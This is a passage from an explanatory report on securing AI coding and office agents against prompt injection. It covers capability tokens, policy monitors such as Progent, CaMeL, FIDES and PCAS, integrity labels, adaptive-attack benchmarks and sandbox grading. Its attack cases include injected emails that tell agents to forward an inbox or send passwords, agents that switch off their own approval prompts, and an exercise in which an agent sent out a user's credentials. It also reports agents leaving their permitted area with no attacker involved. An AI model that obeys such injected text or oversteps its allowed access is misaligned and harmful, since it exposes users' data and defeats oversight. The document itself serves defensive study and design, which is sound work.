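| Landlock | Installed limits on files and connections | A new process started from outside; files opened earlier stay usable |
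| pledge | The groups of system calls given up | Starting another program, unless the first set a list for it |
| Securelevel | Bans that apply to the whole machine | A reboot |

A restriction that starts too late leaves a similar gap in agent products. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which involved code that ran before the user consented to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a project's settings at start-up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. If an attacker had added a hook to those settings, the hook ran immediately. Anthropic changed Claude Code to read and act on project settings only after the user accepts the trust prompt.

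### Tokens that can only be narrowed

The kernel's restrictions apply to processes on one machine. To use a service on another machine, an agent usually presents a token, a piece of data that the service accepts as proof of permission. In 2014, Arnar Birgisson and colleagues described a type of token called a macaroon, whose permissions any holder can narrow without contacting the service.

Macaroons use a keyed hash, a short value that only someone with the right key can compute. The value doesn't reveal the key. The service starts with a secret key K and computes a signature for a new token:

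s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

Anyone who holds the token can add a condition, such as "downloads only". They use the current signature as the key for the next one, then discard the old signature:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "downloads only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "expires at 18:00")

The narrowed token contains the identifier, both conditions and s₂. Its holder can add a third condition by computing s₃ from s₂. Removing the second condition requires s₁, which nobody can work out from s₂. When the token arrives, the service uses K to recompute the chain, compares the result with the token's signature, and checks every condition. It rejects the token if it doesn't recognise a condition.

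Suppose the developer has a token that allows both uploads and downloads on the package server. The developer's software can add a "downloads only" restriction before giving the token to the agent, and the agent can add a restriction to one library before giving it to a helper. The helper can't remove either restriction.

Narrowing a token doesn't remove the broader original, so the developer's software has to keep the original where the agent can't read it. The service can also issue new tokens, and if it answers the agent's renewal request with a full token, the limits last only until the old token expires. A renewal should therefore carry over every condition except the expiry time. The service can withdraw a token early by changing the key K, but that also cancels every other token made from K.

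A macaroon is a string of data, and anyone with a copy can normally use it. An agent allowed to post public messages could include its macaroon in one. A stranger who copied it could then use it within the limits set by its conditions, unless one of those conditions tied it to a particular user or machine.

### Delegation and confinement

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) point out in *Capability Myths Demolished* that in most working capability systems, a program can pass on a capability only through a connection it already has. Critics had long argued that nobody could control who ended up with a capability. The paper traces this belief to a misleading picture of capabilities as keys that anyone may copy and hand to anyone else.

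They illustrated this with an example in which Alice wants to give Bob access to Carol. Alice needs a capability for Carol, because she can't pass on what she lacks. She also needs one for Bob, because messages travel only along capabilities. A transfer therefore can't connect two parties that had no path between them before. An analyst can check that a group of programs is confined by confirming that no path in the capability graph leads from the group to anything outside it.

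The same induction shows that a group can't gain rights from its own operations under the capability rule. The rule also stops the group from giving its rights to outsiders, because the group has no way to reach them.

In 1984, W. E. Boebert made an influential argument against capabilities, which Miller and colleagues later examined. His argument concerns a system with a secret level and a public level. A program at the secret level may read public data but must not write there, because it could leak secrets. A public program has a capability for writing to a public area of memory, and it stores that capability in the same area. The secret program reads the area, picks up the capability, and can then write secrets where the public program can read them.

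The attack works only if a program that can read data can also read capabilities. Systems such as KeyKOS require separate permission for each. The secret program can then read public data but not public capabilities, so it never gets the right to write at that level. Miller and colleagues cite a formal proof that systems with such separate controls can enforce confinement.

Most agents' credentials work like Boebert's capabilities, because an API key or a macaroon is text. An agent can copy one into a file, a package or a note to another agent, and whoever reads it gains the access it grants. A relay that holds the real credential and adds it to the agent's requests is closer to KeyKOS, because the agent can connect to the relay but has no credential to copy. The agent could still carry out requests for others, so confinement also requires limiting whom it can communicate with.

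The access matrix does not show these differences. Miller and colleagues noted that people often treat access lists and capabilities as equivalent because both can represent the same grid. An access list stores a column of the grid with each object, and a capability list stores a row with each subject. But the rules for changing the grid usually differ. In the access-list systems that the researchers knew of, a party that could change one entry for an object could generally edit the object's whole list. A policy that is the same on both systems today may therefore change very differently on each.

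### Taking access back

Miller and colleagues also argued that a capability can be revoked after someone else has it. Instead of giving Bob direct access to Carol, Alice creates a forwarder with two parts. Bob gets the part that passes his messages to Carol, and Alice keeps the part that can switch it off. When Alice uses the switch, the forwarder drops its reference to Carol. Bob still has his capability, but his messages no longer reach Carol.

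If Bob has passed his access on to Ted, Ted loses it too, because Bob could only give him the forwarder. Alice doesn't need to know that Ted exists. David Redell described this method in 1974, and KeyKOS and a later system called EROS both used it, with an optimisation to limit the overhead of long chains of forwarders.

An untrusted party can safely be allowed to revoke its own rights, because revocation only removes access. Revocation can't take back information the party has already read. Anthropic uses a related arrangement in Claude Cowork, where the user's credentials stay in the host's keychain and the virtual machine receives a single-session token with narrower rights. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's own credentials.

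### Policies that a model may narrow but not widen

A fixed policy works poorly for an agent when nobody knows at the start which tools a task will need. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the policy and revises it as the agent works. Ordinary code blocks any tool call that the current policy doesn't allow. The rules cover a tool's arguments as well as its name, so a rule can permit messages to only one recipient.

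Before any revision takes effect, an SMT solver compares the old and new policies. An SMT solver is a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. Here it can look for a tool call c that the new policy P′ allows and the old policy P forbids:

c ∈ P′ and c ∉ P

Progent applies a policy revision automatically if the new policy allows no call that the old one blocked. Any other revision widens the policy and needs approval. To prevent permissions from being added without approval, a revision that removes ten permissions and adds one must count as widening, even though the new policy is smaller overall.

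Shi and colleagues show how this works with a user who asks an agent to carry out the instructions in a particular email:

| New information | Proposed revision | What Progent does |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Allow a search for that email | Uses this as the first policy |
| The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account | Also allow reading mail, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages | Asks for approval |
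| The user's Slack name | Allow Slack messages to that name only | Applies it automatically |
| One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox | Also allow sending email | Asks for approval, which the approver can refuse |

The solver handles the legitimate request to use Slack and the attacker's request to send email the same way, because both widen the policy and both came from an email. Progent can guarantee that someone reviews the request, but the approver decides whether to grant it. The operator chooses the approver and can have Progent refuse all such requests, send them to a person, or accept them all. Refusing them all would have stopped the legitimate task at its second step, and accepting them all would make the guarantee useless.

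Shi and colleagues proved that the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals, even if an attacker controls the model that writes the revisions. If the last approval produced policy Pₖ, then every later policy satisfies

Pₙ ⊆ Pₙ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ Pₖ

until the next approval. This is the same induction, applied to policies. The proof doesn't show that the first policy was suitable, and a language model wrote that one too.

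Progent was also tested as a whole system on two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, in which agents carry out everyday tasks while reading planted injections, it cut the rate of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another agent-security benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These results could change with the models, the policies or the approval setting, but the proof would still hold.

*The Same Zero* (2026) argues that two defences with identical attack rates can offer different guarantees. It classifies Progent's check on each tool call as a permission policy, which is only as good as its author, and Progent's limit on revisions as a property backed by a theorem.

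Only 6% of policy revisions on AgentDojo needed approval, so Shi and colleagues conclude that a human approver would have little work. This is reasonable for tasks like those in the benchmark, but a coding agent that keeps needing new tools and folders might ask for approval much more often. The figure also doesn't measure how well people would judge the requests, which include all the dangerous revisions.

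### Signed limits for agents and their helpers

Progent controls how one agent's policy changes. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for agents that create helpers or work with agents from other organisations. Each agent has an identity card, a digitally signed record of who built it, what code it runs, who operates it and where. The card also sets S_max, the most the agent may ever do. Software outside the agent holds the private key, so the agent can't sign a more permissive card for itself.

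Several parties can limit the same agent. Its developer sets a maximum, the operator grants some of it, and the security software can narrow it further for the situation at hand. The agent may do only what all three allow:

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

Intersecting the three sets lets each party tighten the limit without the others' agreement, but no party can loosen it alone. If the system combined the sets with a union instead, one careless party could undo the restrictions set by the other two.

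To create a helper, an agent has to send a request to the security software, which checks that the helper's rights are a subset of the agent's own. The software also limits how many generations of helpers there can be, and a helper's card can't outlast its parent's. Revoking an agent's card cancels the cards of all its descendants at once. Redell's forwarders have a similar effect, but AgentKernel requires a central record of which agent created which.

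When two agents work together, they receive a temporary token whose rights can't exceed those that both have:

S_session ⊆ S_max(A) ∩ S_max(B)

An agent that may read passwords and another that may send mail can't combine the two rights in such a token. They might still combine them in practice if the first can send the second a password in an ordinary message, since the second could then mail it using its own permission.

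Zou and colleagues describe the boundary as one that no agent can get around, but they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that this requires an installation that leaves the agent no other route to the model, its tools or its storage, such as a leftover credential or a direct connection. They also say that the trusted computing base is not small, because it includes the registry that issues the cards, the local security software and all its checks. Their stated contributions are an analysis of the problem, the architecture, a security analysis and a comparison with other systems, and do not include an experiment. The subset rule would keep helpers within their parents' limits if correct code applied it every time, but there are no attack tests comparable to those for Progent.

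*Conflux* (2026) extends the intersection to everyone who influenced a request. If a stranger's email led an agent to request a payment, the request has only the permissions that the user and the stranger share, which presumably don't include paying from the user's account. The paper proves confinement if the system records all influences accurately. Its AgentDojo runs covered only operations that read data, so they did not test requests such as payments.

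### Grading a sandbox by whether anyone can undo it

The scale from 0 to 4 that the TechRadar article recommended comes from *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open project that grades products on seven layers, including isolation, files, network access and credentials. In its scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, the grades are closely tied to whether a restriction can be reversed. Landlock and seccomp score 3 because they cannot be weakened once applied, "even by the operator during the session". That claim is slightly too strong for seccomp, given the exception for privileged debuggers.

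Under the guide, a sandbox with an escape hatch, meaning any way to bypass its restrictions, can score no more than 1, however good the rest of it is. Approval by a person earns no score, because the control then comes from the person rather than the sandbox.

Claude Code shows how hard the rule is to apply. The taxonomy gives it 3 for isolation because it uses the operating system's own sandboxing features. That score is reasonable for a command inside the sandbox, which can't remove the limits. But a Claude Code process outside the sandbox can start a command without it. If the confined party is the whole agent, this is an escape hatch, and the guide's own rule would reduce the score to 1. The lower score is more informative about prompt injection, because an injected prompt steers the agent and not just a single command.

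An irreversible limit can also restrict the wrong things. The taxonomy gives E2B, a service that runs agents' code in small virtual machines, 4 for isolation but 1 for credentials, because the agent can read any secrets stored in its environment. According to the taxonomy, the most common setup combines a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, which creates a false sense of security. By the induction, the agent's rights can't grow, but it starts with enough rights to leak the secrets.

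The published scores are provisional. The first version is still open to community review, and TechRadar notes that its compilers inferred nearly every entry from documentation without testing the product. Under the guide, scores of 3 and above should ideally rest on hands-on tests.

### Claude Code and Claude Cowork

Anthropic built its two products for different users. Claude Code is for developers, who can usually read a shell command and judge whether it should run outside the sandbox, so the product's outer process is allowed to make exceptions. The sandbox still reduced permission prompts by 84%. But a tired user can approve an unwise exception, and an injected prompt can also lead to one.

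Cowork is for people who may never have used a shell. Anthropic reasoned that they couldn't be expected to judge such exceptions, so it wanted a boundary that was always on. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine as an ordinary Linux user. The machine could access only two folders on the host, the one the user had chosen and one containing Claude's settings. Two of the six isolation mechanisms ran outside the guest kernel, so they would have kept working even if the agent had gained root inside the virtual machine.

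The user could still widen the agent's access by choosing another folder or adding a connector to an outside service, so this version satisfied the induction's first assumption only while the user made no such change. Unlike in Claude Code, nothing in the product could make an exception in the middle of a task.

Anthropic later moved two parts of Cowork out of the virtual machine:

| Part | Claude Code | Cowork, first version | Cowork, later version |
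|---|---|---|---|
| Software that runs the agent | Host | Virtual machine | Host |
| Code that the agent executes | Sandbox, unless the outer process makes an exception | Virtual machine | Virtual machine |
| Local tool servers | Not part of this comparison | Virtual machine | Host |

The first move, which put the agent's own software on the host, was for reliability. Before it, if the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working and the agent couldn't help the user find the cause. Now Claude can still respond when the machine fails. Willison described a similar arrangement in 2026 as the "external sandbox" pattern, in which the agent runs outside the sandbox that contains the code it executes.

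Anthropic moved the local tool servers out of the virtual machine because they were harder to audit there and updates to the machine could break the software they depended on. Some also had to work with programs on the host, such as databases, and could never have run inside. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

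Anthropic says that moving the agent's software onto the host had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls the files and network connections available to the code that the agent executes. But the software, which reads the model's output and acts on it, now runs outside those controls and is therefore part of the trusted computing base for protecting the host. A flaw in it could expose the user's other files. In the first version, an attacker would also have had to break out of the virtual machine to reach them.

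Moving the tool servers to the host probably added more risk. A server on the host can use whatever rights the user's account gives it, and the agent can send it requests. If one of those servers can read any file, a hijacked agent may be able to read files outside the chosen folder without escaping the virtual machine. Anthropic published no measurement of this added risk, which will vary with the servers each administrator allows. An installation with no local servers avoids it.

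## Letting only trusted data trigger an action

In the Progent example, the request for Slack access came from the message the user had told the agent to act on, and the request to send email came from another message, written by an attacker. Software that recorded which text led to each request could treat the two requests differently.

### Integrity labels and Biba's rule

An integrity label on data records how far the designer trusts the data's source to influence actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual scheme, which has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. For the coding agent, the developer's request would get T, and a web page or a comment in a stranger's library would get U.

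A value that derives from several others takes the least trusted of their labels. If ⊔ stands for combining two labels, then

T ⊔ T = T  T ⊔ U = U  U ⊔ U = U

so one untrusted sentence makes a whole summary untrusted. Labels for secrecy combine just as cautiously. If each document's label lists the people who may read it, a summary of two documents may go only to people on both lists.

Some schemes have more levels. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) ranks five kinds of source from most to least trusted: the system's instructions, the user's messages, trusted tool output, untrusted tool output and tool descriptions. Tool descriptions come last because a malicious tool server can rewrite them.

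Kenneth Biba of MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government, set out rules for integrity levels in the 1970s. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies two of them to agents. A program that reads data below its own level drops to that level, and a program may not write to anything above its level. An agent that starts at T therefore drops to U when it reads a web page, and can no longer take an action that requires T, such as making a payment. If it didn't drop, it would keep its full authority after reading an attacker's text.

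In an ordinary program, a tool can trace which inputs went into a value. Nobody can do this reliably inside a language model, so a cautious system gives each output the combined label of everything in the model's context, which is all the text the model has in front of it:

label(output) = label(x₁) ⊔ label(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

A single web page then makes every later tool call untrusted. Much of the work on labels for agents tries to avoid this while keeping the protection.

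### Robust declassification and a matching rule for permissions

Useful programs sometimes have to break strict label rules. A payroll program that publishes the average salary releases information that depends on secrets. Security researchers call such a deliberate release declassification. An attacker might influence what is released, for example by having the program average a group with only one member.

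In 2001 Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed a condition called robust declassification, which requires that an attacker who can interfere with a system learn no more than one who only watches it. They later worked with Andrei Sabelfeld to turn this into a rule that a tool can check in a program's source code. The rule is that untrusted data may not influence whether information is released or which information is released.

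A similar condition can govern relaxing operations. Suppose a decision d gives subject s the right r over object o, and write I(x) for the combined label of everything that influenced x. The system should make the grant only if

I(d) = I(s) = I(r) = I(o) = T

In other words, an attacker must control neither whether a permission widens nor what it widens to. For the coding agent's network allowlist, the condition works out like this:

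| Request | Label of the decision | Label of the server's address | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer types a request to allow a particular server | T | T | Allowed |
| A web page tells the agent to allow a server | U | U | Refused |
| A web page persuades the agent to turn on a server that the developer had listed as optional | U | T | Refused |
| The developer tells the agent to allow whichever server the error message names | T | U | Refused |

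If the system checked only the decision, anyone who could influence the error message could choose the server.

The condition would also have stopped the kind of flaw that let coding agents switch off their own approval prompts in 2025. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) uses one such case, involving the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, as a test. The instruction came from a comment in a source file, so the decision would have been labelled U.

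Refusing every request that involves untrusted data would be impractical, since an agent often gets the name of a library it needs from an untrusted error message. The system can instead raise a value's label from U to T, which is called endorsement. A person can endorse the library's name by confirming it, or a program can do so by finding it on an approved list. In conventional software, programmers write endorsements into the code in advance. Dongol points out that an agent's model determines its behaviour anew for each task, so someone would have to write new endorsements each time.

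### CaMeL on one email task

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. Suppose the developer writes, "Send Bob the test report he asked for in his latest email."

1. A planning model reads the developer's request and the list of tools. It writes a short program that looks up Bob's address, fetches his latest email, finds out which report he wants, opens that file and sends it to him.
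2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program one line at a time. It fetches the email without showing the text to the planning model.
3. The interpreter gives the text to a second model, which has no tools, and asks it for the name of the report. The answer has to fit a format that the program specifies.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their tags.
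5. Before it sends anything, the interpreter checks the call against the policy.

By the last step, the tags might look like this:

| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's address | The developer's contacts | The developer |
| Text of the email | Bob | The developer and Bob |
| Name of the report | Bob's email, by way of the second model | The developer and Bob |
| The report | The project's files | The developer's team, including Bob |

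Debenedetti and colleagues call these tags capabilities, but they are not the unforgeable references that Hardy meant by the word. A policy might require that the recipient's address come from a trusted source and that the recipient be allowed to read the attachment. Both conditions are met here, so the interpreter sends the report.

Suppose the email also contains hidden instructions to send the developer's passwords to a stranger. The planning model never reads them, so the program has no step that sends the passwords. The second model reads them but can only return a file name. If it returns the name of the password file, the policy blocks the message because Bob isn't allowed to read that file.

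The second model could still return the name of the wrong report, and if Bob is allowed to read that one too, the interpreter will send it. Robust declassification would not allow this, because untrusted text determined what was released. A stricter policy could require the developer to confirm the file name, but that would interrupt a task meant to save time.

CaMeL also works only when the steps can be planned in advance. If the developer writes, "Do whatever Bob asks in his email," the planning model can't write the program without reading the email. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem for defences of this kind, because the untrusted text has to determine the action.

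### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system from Microsoft. FIDES lets the model choose each step after the last one returns its results, as an ordinary agent does, while keeping the model's context trusted. When a tool returns data that would lower the context's label, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents.

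This is enough for some tasks. Write A(d) for the set of action sequences that solve a task when the data is d. Costa and colleagues call the task data-independent if at least one sequence works for all possible data:

⋂ A(d) ≠ ∅

Forwarding the latest email to a colleague is a data-independent task, but carrying out today's items on a to-do list isn't, because the right actions depend on the list's contents.

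For tasks of the second sort, the model can send a question about a hidden variable to another model that has no tools. FIDES forces the answer into a fixed form, such as yes or no, and records the form in the label. A policy can then accept a yes or no from an untrusted source where it would reject free text, since one word can't contain instructions. An attacker could still make the answer wrong, so the designer has to decide which actions may depend on it.

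FIDES checks labels for secrecy as well as integrity. Costa and colleagues show that this kind of tracking can enforce safety properties and explicit secrecy. Explicit secrecy covers secrets that flow directly into a message, but not information that an outsider could infer from the agent's choice of action.

### PCAS

*Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents PCAS, which keeps a graph of events in place of a single label for each value. Each message, tool result and tool call is a point in the graph, with arrows from the events that it depended on. Before an agent acts, a monitor follows the arrows backwards to collect everything that could have influenced the action, then checks the result against a set of rules:

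P(action, everything it depends on) = allow or deny

If one agent reads a web page and sends a message to another, the second agent's actions also depend on the page. A monitor with a separate record for each agent would lose that connection.

The rules can check more than whether data is trusted. For example, a rule can require that a supervisor approved access to a medical record before the request. PCAS adds its checks to an existing agent, whereas CaMeL requires a new agent built around its interpreter.

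To limit how much the labels block, Palumbo and colleagues also tested a rule under which the monitor stops an email only if it is going to an outsider and the agent has read both untrusted and sensitive data. An agent that has read only public web pages can still email anyone. With GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, a planted instruction caused a leak in all five runs when the only defence was a written rule. There were no leaks in 15 runs under this and two other PCAS policies, and the agent completed a harmless task every time. All these runs used one scenario, so they confirm that the monitor works but are weak evidence of how often it would interfere with legitimate work.

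### Labels on agents and tools

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) take a simpler approach with SEAgent, described in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. The operator gives each agent, tool and database fixed labels. The software records how information moves among them, and rules determine which paths to allow, block or refer to the user. This is mandatory access control, meaning the parties it controls can't change the labels or the rules.

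In one of their case studies, an agent runs a house with an owner and guests. Guests can leave messages, and the owner can ask the agent to read them aloud. A rule could block any path from a guest's message to the tool that opens the front door, even if the owner asked the agent to read the message.

Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action outside T, the smallest set of actions that the user's request needs:

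action ∉ T

It is usually impossible to list this set in advance, so the labels and rules only approximate it. The approximation is coarse because each label applies to a whole tool. A mail tool delivers messages from both the user's manager and strangers, and a single label has to cover them all. Anthropic similarly points out that a connector to an outside service can pass a security review and still load a hostile file into the model's context. But labelling a dozen tools once is much less work than tracking every value.

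### Results on fixed tests

AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Progent was also tested, is the most common test for these designs:

| Design | Test and models | Successful attacks | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, with OpenAI's o3 | None within its threat model | 77% of tasks, against 84% with no defence |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 | None, with appropriate policies | 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o, 16% more with o1 |
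| SEAgent | AgentDojo and InjecAgent for attacks, API-Bank and an AWS benchmark for useful work | None | About the same success rate as an unprotected agent |
| PCAS | Six customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | Not an injection test | 93% of runs passed, against 48% with written rules |

The CaMeL figures come from Narisetty and colleagues, who also note that CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as an undefended agent.

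FIDES needs its policy as well as its labels. Without policy checks, practical attacks succeeded against every design that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES. Hiding data in variables also reduced useful work by 6.3% compared with a basic agent when neither had policy checks. The gain from GPT-4o to o1 suggests that stronger models handle the variables better, and both models are now old.

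Palumbo and colleagues report that policy compliance rose from 48% to 93% with PCAS, but these figures are the share of runs that passed the task (43 of 90 and 84 of 90). They chose the six tasks to provoke particular violations. Two of them, in which a customer pressed for a cancellation that the airline's rules didn't allow, account for 28 of the 41 extra passes. The result is therefore good evidence that a monitor beats a written rule when an agent is likely to break the rule, but not that the gain would be similar across all customer service.

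None of the runs with PCAS broke a rule. Six of them failed, all with GPT-5.2, and Palumbo and colleagues attribute these failures to reasoning errors, such as choosing the wrong payment method. On the booking task, GPT-5.2 passed four of five runs without PCAS and two of five with it, but with so few runs the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Attackers who know the defence

Narisetty and colleagues argue that the zero attack success rates on a fixed benchmark are less reassuring than they look, because the benchmark's attacks predate the defence. Twelve earlier defences, which tried to make the model resist injections or to detect them, had mostly reported attack success near zero. When researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

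In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues ran an adaptive test of a defence outside the model. They chose Progent, which doesn't track where data came from, and used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and as the writer of Progent's policies. The standard attack tried to make the agent act. The adaptive one also presented the harmful action as a routine, authorised step, in the hope that the policy-writing model would permit it. The results are averages over three runs on part of AgentDojo:

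| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack was less successful on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording was also less persuasive to the agent, so the low figure may reflect a weak attack. They tried only one kind of adaptive attack, and they work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle. Their work had not been peer reviewed.

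In this setting, the agent with Progent completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls, although a stronger model might do better.

The test barely covers label-based designs. An attacker who knew that a system used labels would try to get hostile text labeled as trusted, corrupt a value that the policy lets through, or persuade whoever endorses requests. Narisetty and colleagues include such attacks in a protocol for future tests. Until someone runs those attacks, the zeros for CaMeL, FIDES and SEAgent apply only to known attacks and the cases that their proofs cover.

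### Formal verdicts on agent designs

Two papers from November 2026 use proofs to evaluate designs of this kind. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. An agent is relatively secure if it leaks nothing that the reference agent couldn't also be made to leak. A stricter standard, under which nothing an attacker receives may depend on the user's data, would forbid a calendar assistant from telling people when its owner is free.

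Dongol proved or refuted this for 25 small example agents, with software that checks every step of the proofs. A few of the verdicts concern when to remove a permission and how to give it back:

| Design | Relatively secure? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can fetch web pages after reading a stranger's email | No | An injected request can carry private data to the attacker's site |
| The monitor withdraws web access at the first untrusted read | Yes | The monitor refuses the injected request |
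| The plan gives up the right to send after reading the email and then a secret | No | The model can obey the email before the right is gone |
| The user approves the next use of the sending tool | No | An injected message can use up the approval |
| The user approves one exact message | Only if the attacker can't observe timing | The message may go out early, which reveals whether it matched the private data |

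The main theorem covers the second of these designs in general. The agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if by the first untrusted read the monitor has permanently withdrawn every tool that an injection could use. This is close to Biba's rule. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single call and that the model's timing doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses.

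The verdicts on approval support requiring I(o), as well as I(d), to be T. When the user approves a tool rather than a particular message, the decision is trusted but the attacker chooses the message's contents.

A poor agent can still count as "relatively secure". An agent whose monitor refuses every call passes the test, because the reference agent has the same monitor and can't do anything either. Dongol's paper on integrity gives a more worrying example. A user asks an agent to pay an invoice from an email. The agent fails if hidden text adds a second payment, since the reference agent would pay only once. But it passes if hidden text changes the payee, because an attacker who could write the invoice could have named that payee on it. The weakness in that case is the plan, which pays whomever the invoice names.

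That paper also shows that secrecy and integrity must be tested together. In one model of a support desk, an injection makes the agent accept any customer's credentials. The agent passes the separate tests because, for each violation, some run of the reference agent does the same. It fails the joint test because no single run of the reference agent both leaks the data and has the same effects. This single-run requirement is the relative version of a property derived from robust declassification.

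All these results concern agents whose plan is fixed before they read untrusted text. The coding agent chooses each call as it goes, so a reference agent has no fixed plan to follow, and the verdicts don't apply directly to the coding agent.

### What a refusal reveals

A monitor can leak information by refusing a request. Suppose an injected instruction leads an agent to ask for a protected file. The monitor refuses, but its message shows that the file exists. The agent then reveals this to an outsider in an email that the policy allows. The email's labels give no reason to block it, because no protected data reached the agent. An attacker who collects many refusals could work out much of the policy.

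Chinaei calls this causality laundering and describes a monitor that records each refusal in a graph like the one in PCAS. The monitor links the refusal to the agent's next tool call and treats that call as possibly influenced by the protected item. This link is a guess, because nobody can see how the refusal affected the model, so the monitor will sometimes flag harmless calls. In a small test, it blocked all three attacks, while a simpler monitor without the graph blocked none.

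A designer could also give the same uninformative answer to every forbidden request, whether or not the file exists, but agents benefit from knowing why a request failed. PCAS tells the agent which rule it broke and often what to do instead, which helps it find a permitted way to finish the task. CaMeL has related leaks, which its designers demonstrated. In one, a visible action depended on a secret without containing it, and in another, an attacker's text could trigger an error that revealed information.

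### When nearly everything is untrusted

The coding agent reads strangers' code, documentation and error messages within minutes of starting work. Under Biba's rule it would drop to U almost at once and lose permission to do anything important. Variables don't help much, because the model has to read the code to fix the bug, and a yes-or-no answer is rarely enough to describe a bug.

A designer can apply the label check only to actions with serious consequences. After reading untrusted text, the agent could still edit files and run tests inside its sandbox, but changing the network allowlist would require a T label. This approach suits operations that relax permission limits because they are fairly rare and the developer can usually request them directly. Requests that begin with an error message would still need endorsement, so the developer would have to stop and confirm each one.

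Labels also don't stop a hostile document from leading the agent to write a misleading summary, because they control only actions. No tool call breaks a rule, but the summary does harm when a person believes it.

### Who writes the rules and assigns the labels

A monitor enforces only the rules it has. Palumbo and colleagues wrote theirs with help from Claude Code and reviewed them by hand. *NOMOS* (2026) instead had a language model turn written policies into checks. On an airline's policy, 10 generated rules did about as well as 16 handwritten ones. But the model extracted rules from only six of the airline policy's eight sections, and from eight of twelve in a retailer's policy. Breaches of a clause that never becomes a rule aren't counted as violations, so a system can have a perfect score and still ignore part of its policy.

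Some mistakes are easier to catch. In the same study, a stronger model wrote several rules that referred to information the tool never receives, and an automatic check rejected them.

Someone also has to give each piece of data its first label, and every later decision depends on that label. Narisetty and colleagues say that none of the systems they surveyed specifies this step well enough. They write that FIDES, as deployed, treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Treating unlabeled data as untrusted would be safer, but it would block more legitimate work until someone added the missing labels.

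Choosing the initial label for data is harder when the data comes from a helper agent. A helper can read a web page and return a short list of facts, which keeps the raw text away from the main agent. Anthropic warns that if the main agent trusts the helper's report more than it would trust the page, an attacker has a new way in. Under the usual rule for combining labels, the report would keep the page's label, U (untrusted).

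### Mistakes and trusted sources

In both the Siren tests and the experiments with Gemini CLI, agents left their permitted area with no attacker involved. This casts doubt on the assumption by SEAgent's designers that an agent oversteps its limits only when hostile input leads it to. An integrity check would not stop an agent that had read only trusted data, and Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models make mistakes even then. A rule that applies whatever the data's source, such as a ban on writing outside the workspace, covers these cases, and Palumbo and colleagues treat the agent as untrusted from the start for this reason. Labels are therefore a poor substitute for fixed limits, though they can be used to decide when to relax one.

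Trusted input can also contain an attack. In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, an employee received an email that looked like a colleague's request for help and pasted the prompt it contained into Claude Code, which then sent out the employee's credentials. Because the prompt came from the user, it would have carried the label T. CaMeL's planning model would probably have included the transfer in its plan. Robust declassification would also have allowed the release, because the decision to send and the choice of what to send were both trusted. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

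A secrecy label on the credentials could have blocked the transfer if the policy did not let the employee override it by asking. Such a label would be a fixed limit on where the credentials may go.

Anthropic's researchers later shared the prompt in the company's Slack while discussing the result, and someone noticed that some internal agents read Slack. Those agents would have received the prompt as tool output, labeled U. Software could also treat pasted text as untrusted, which would have caught the email. But developers also paste instructions they want the agent to follow, so the software would have to ask them whether each pasted text was meant as an instruction.

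## Approval by a person or by a second model

When a coding agent takes a library's name from an error message, a system that tracks integrity labels has to ask somebody to confirm the name. Progent requires approval whenever a revision widens its policy, and many products ask the user before running a risky command. Approval gives the agent a permission it did not have, so it relaxes the limit, which is then only as reliable as the approver.

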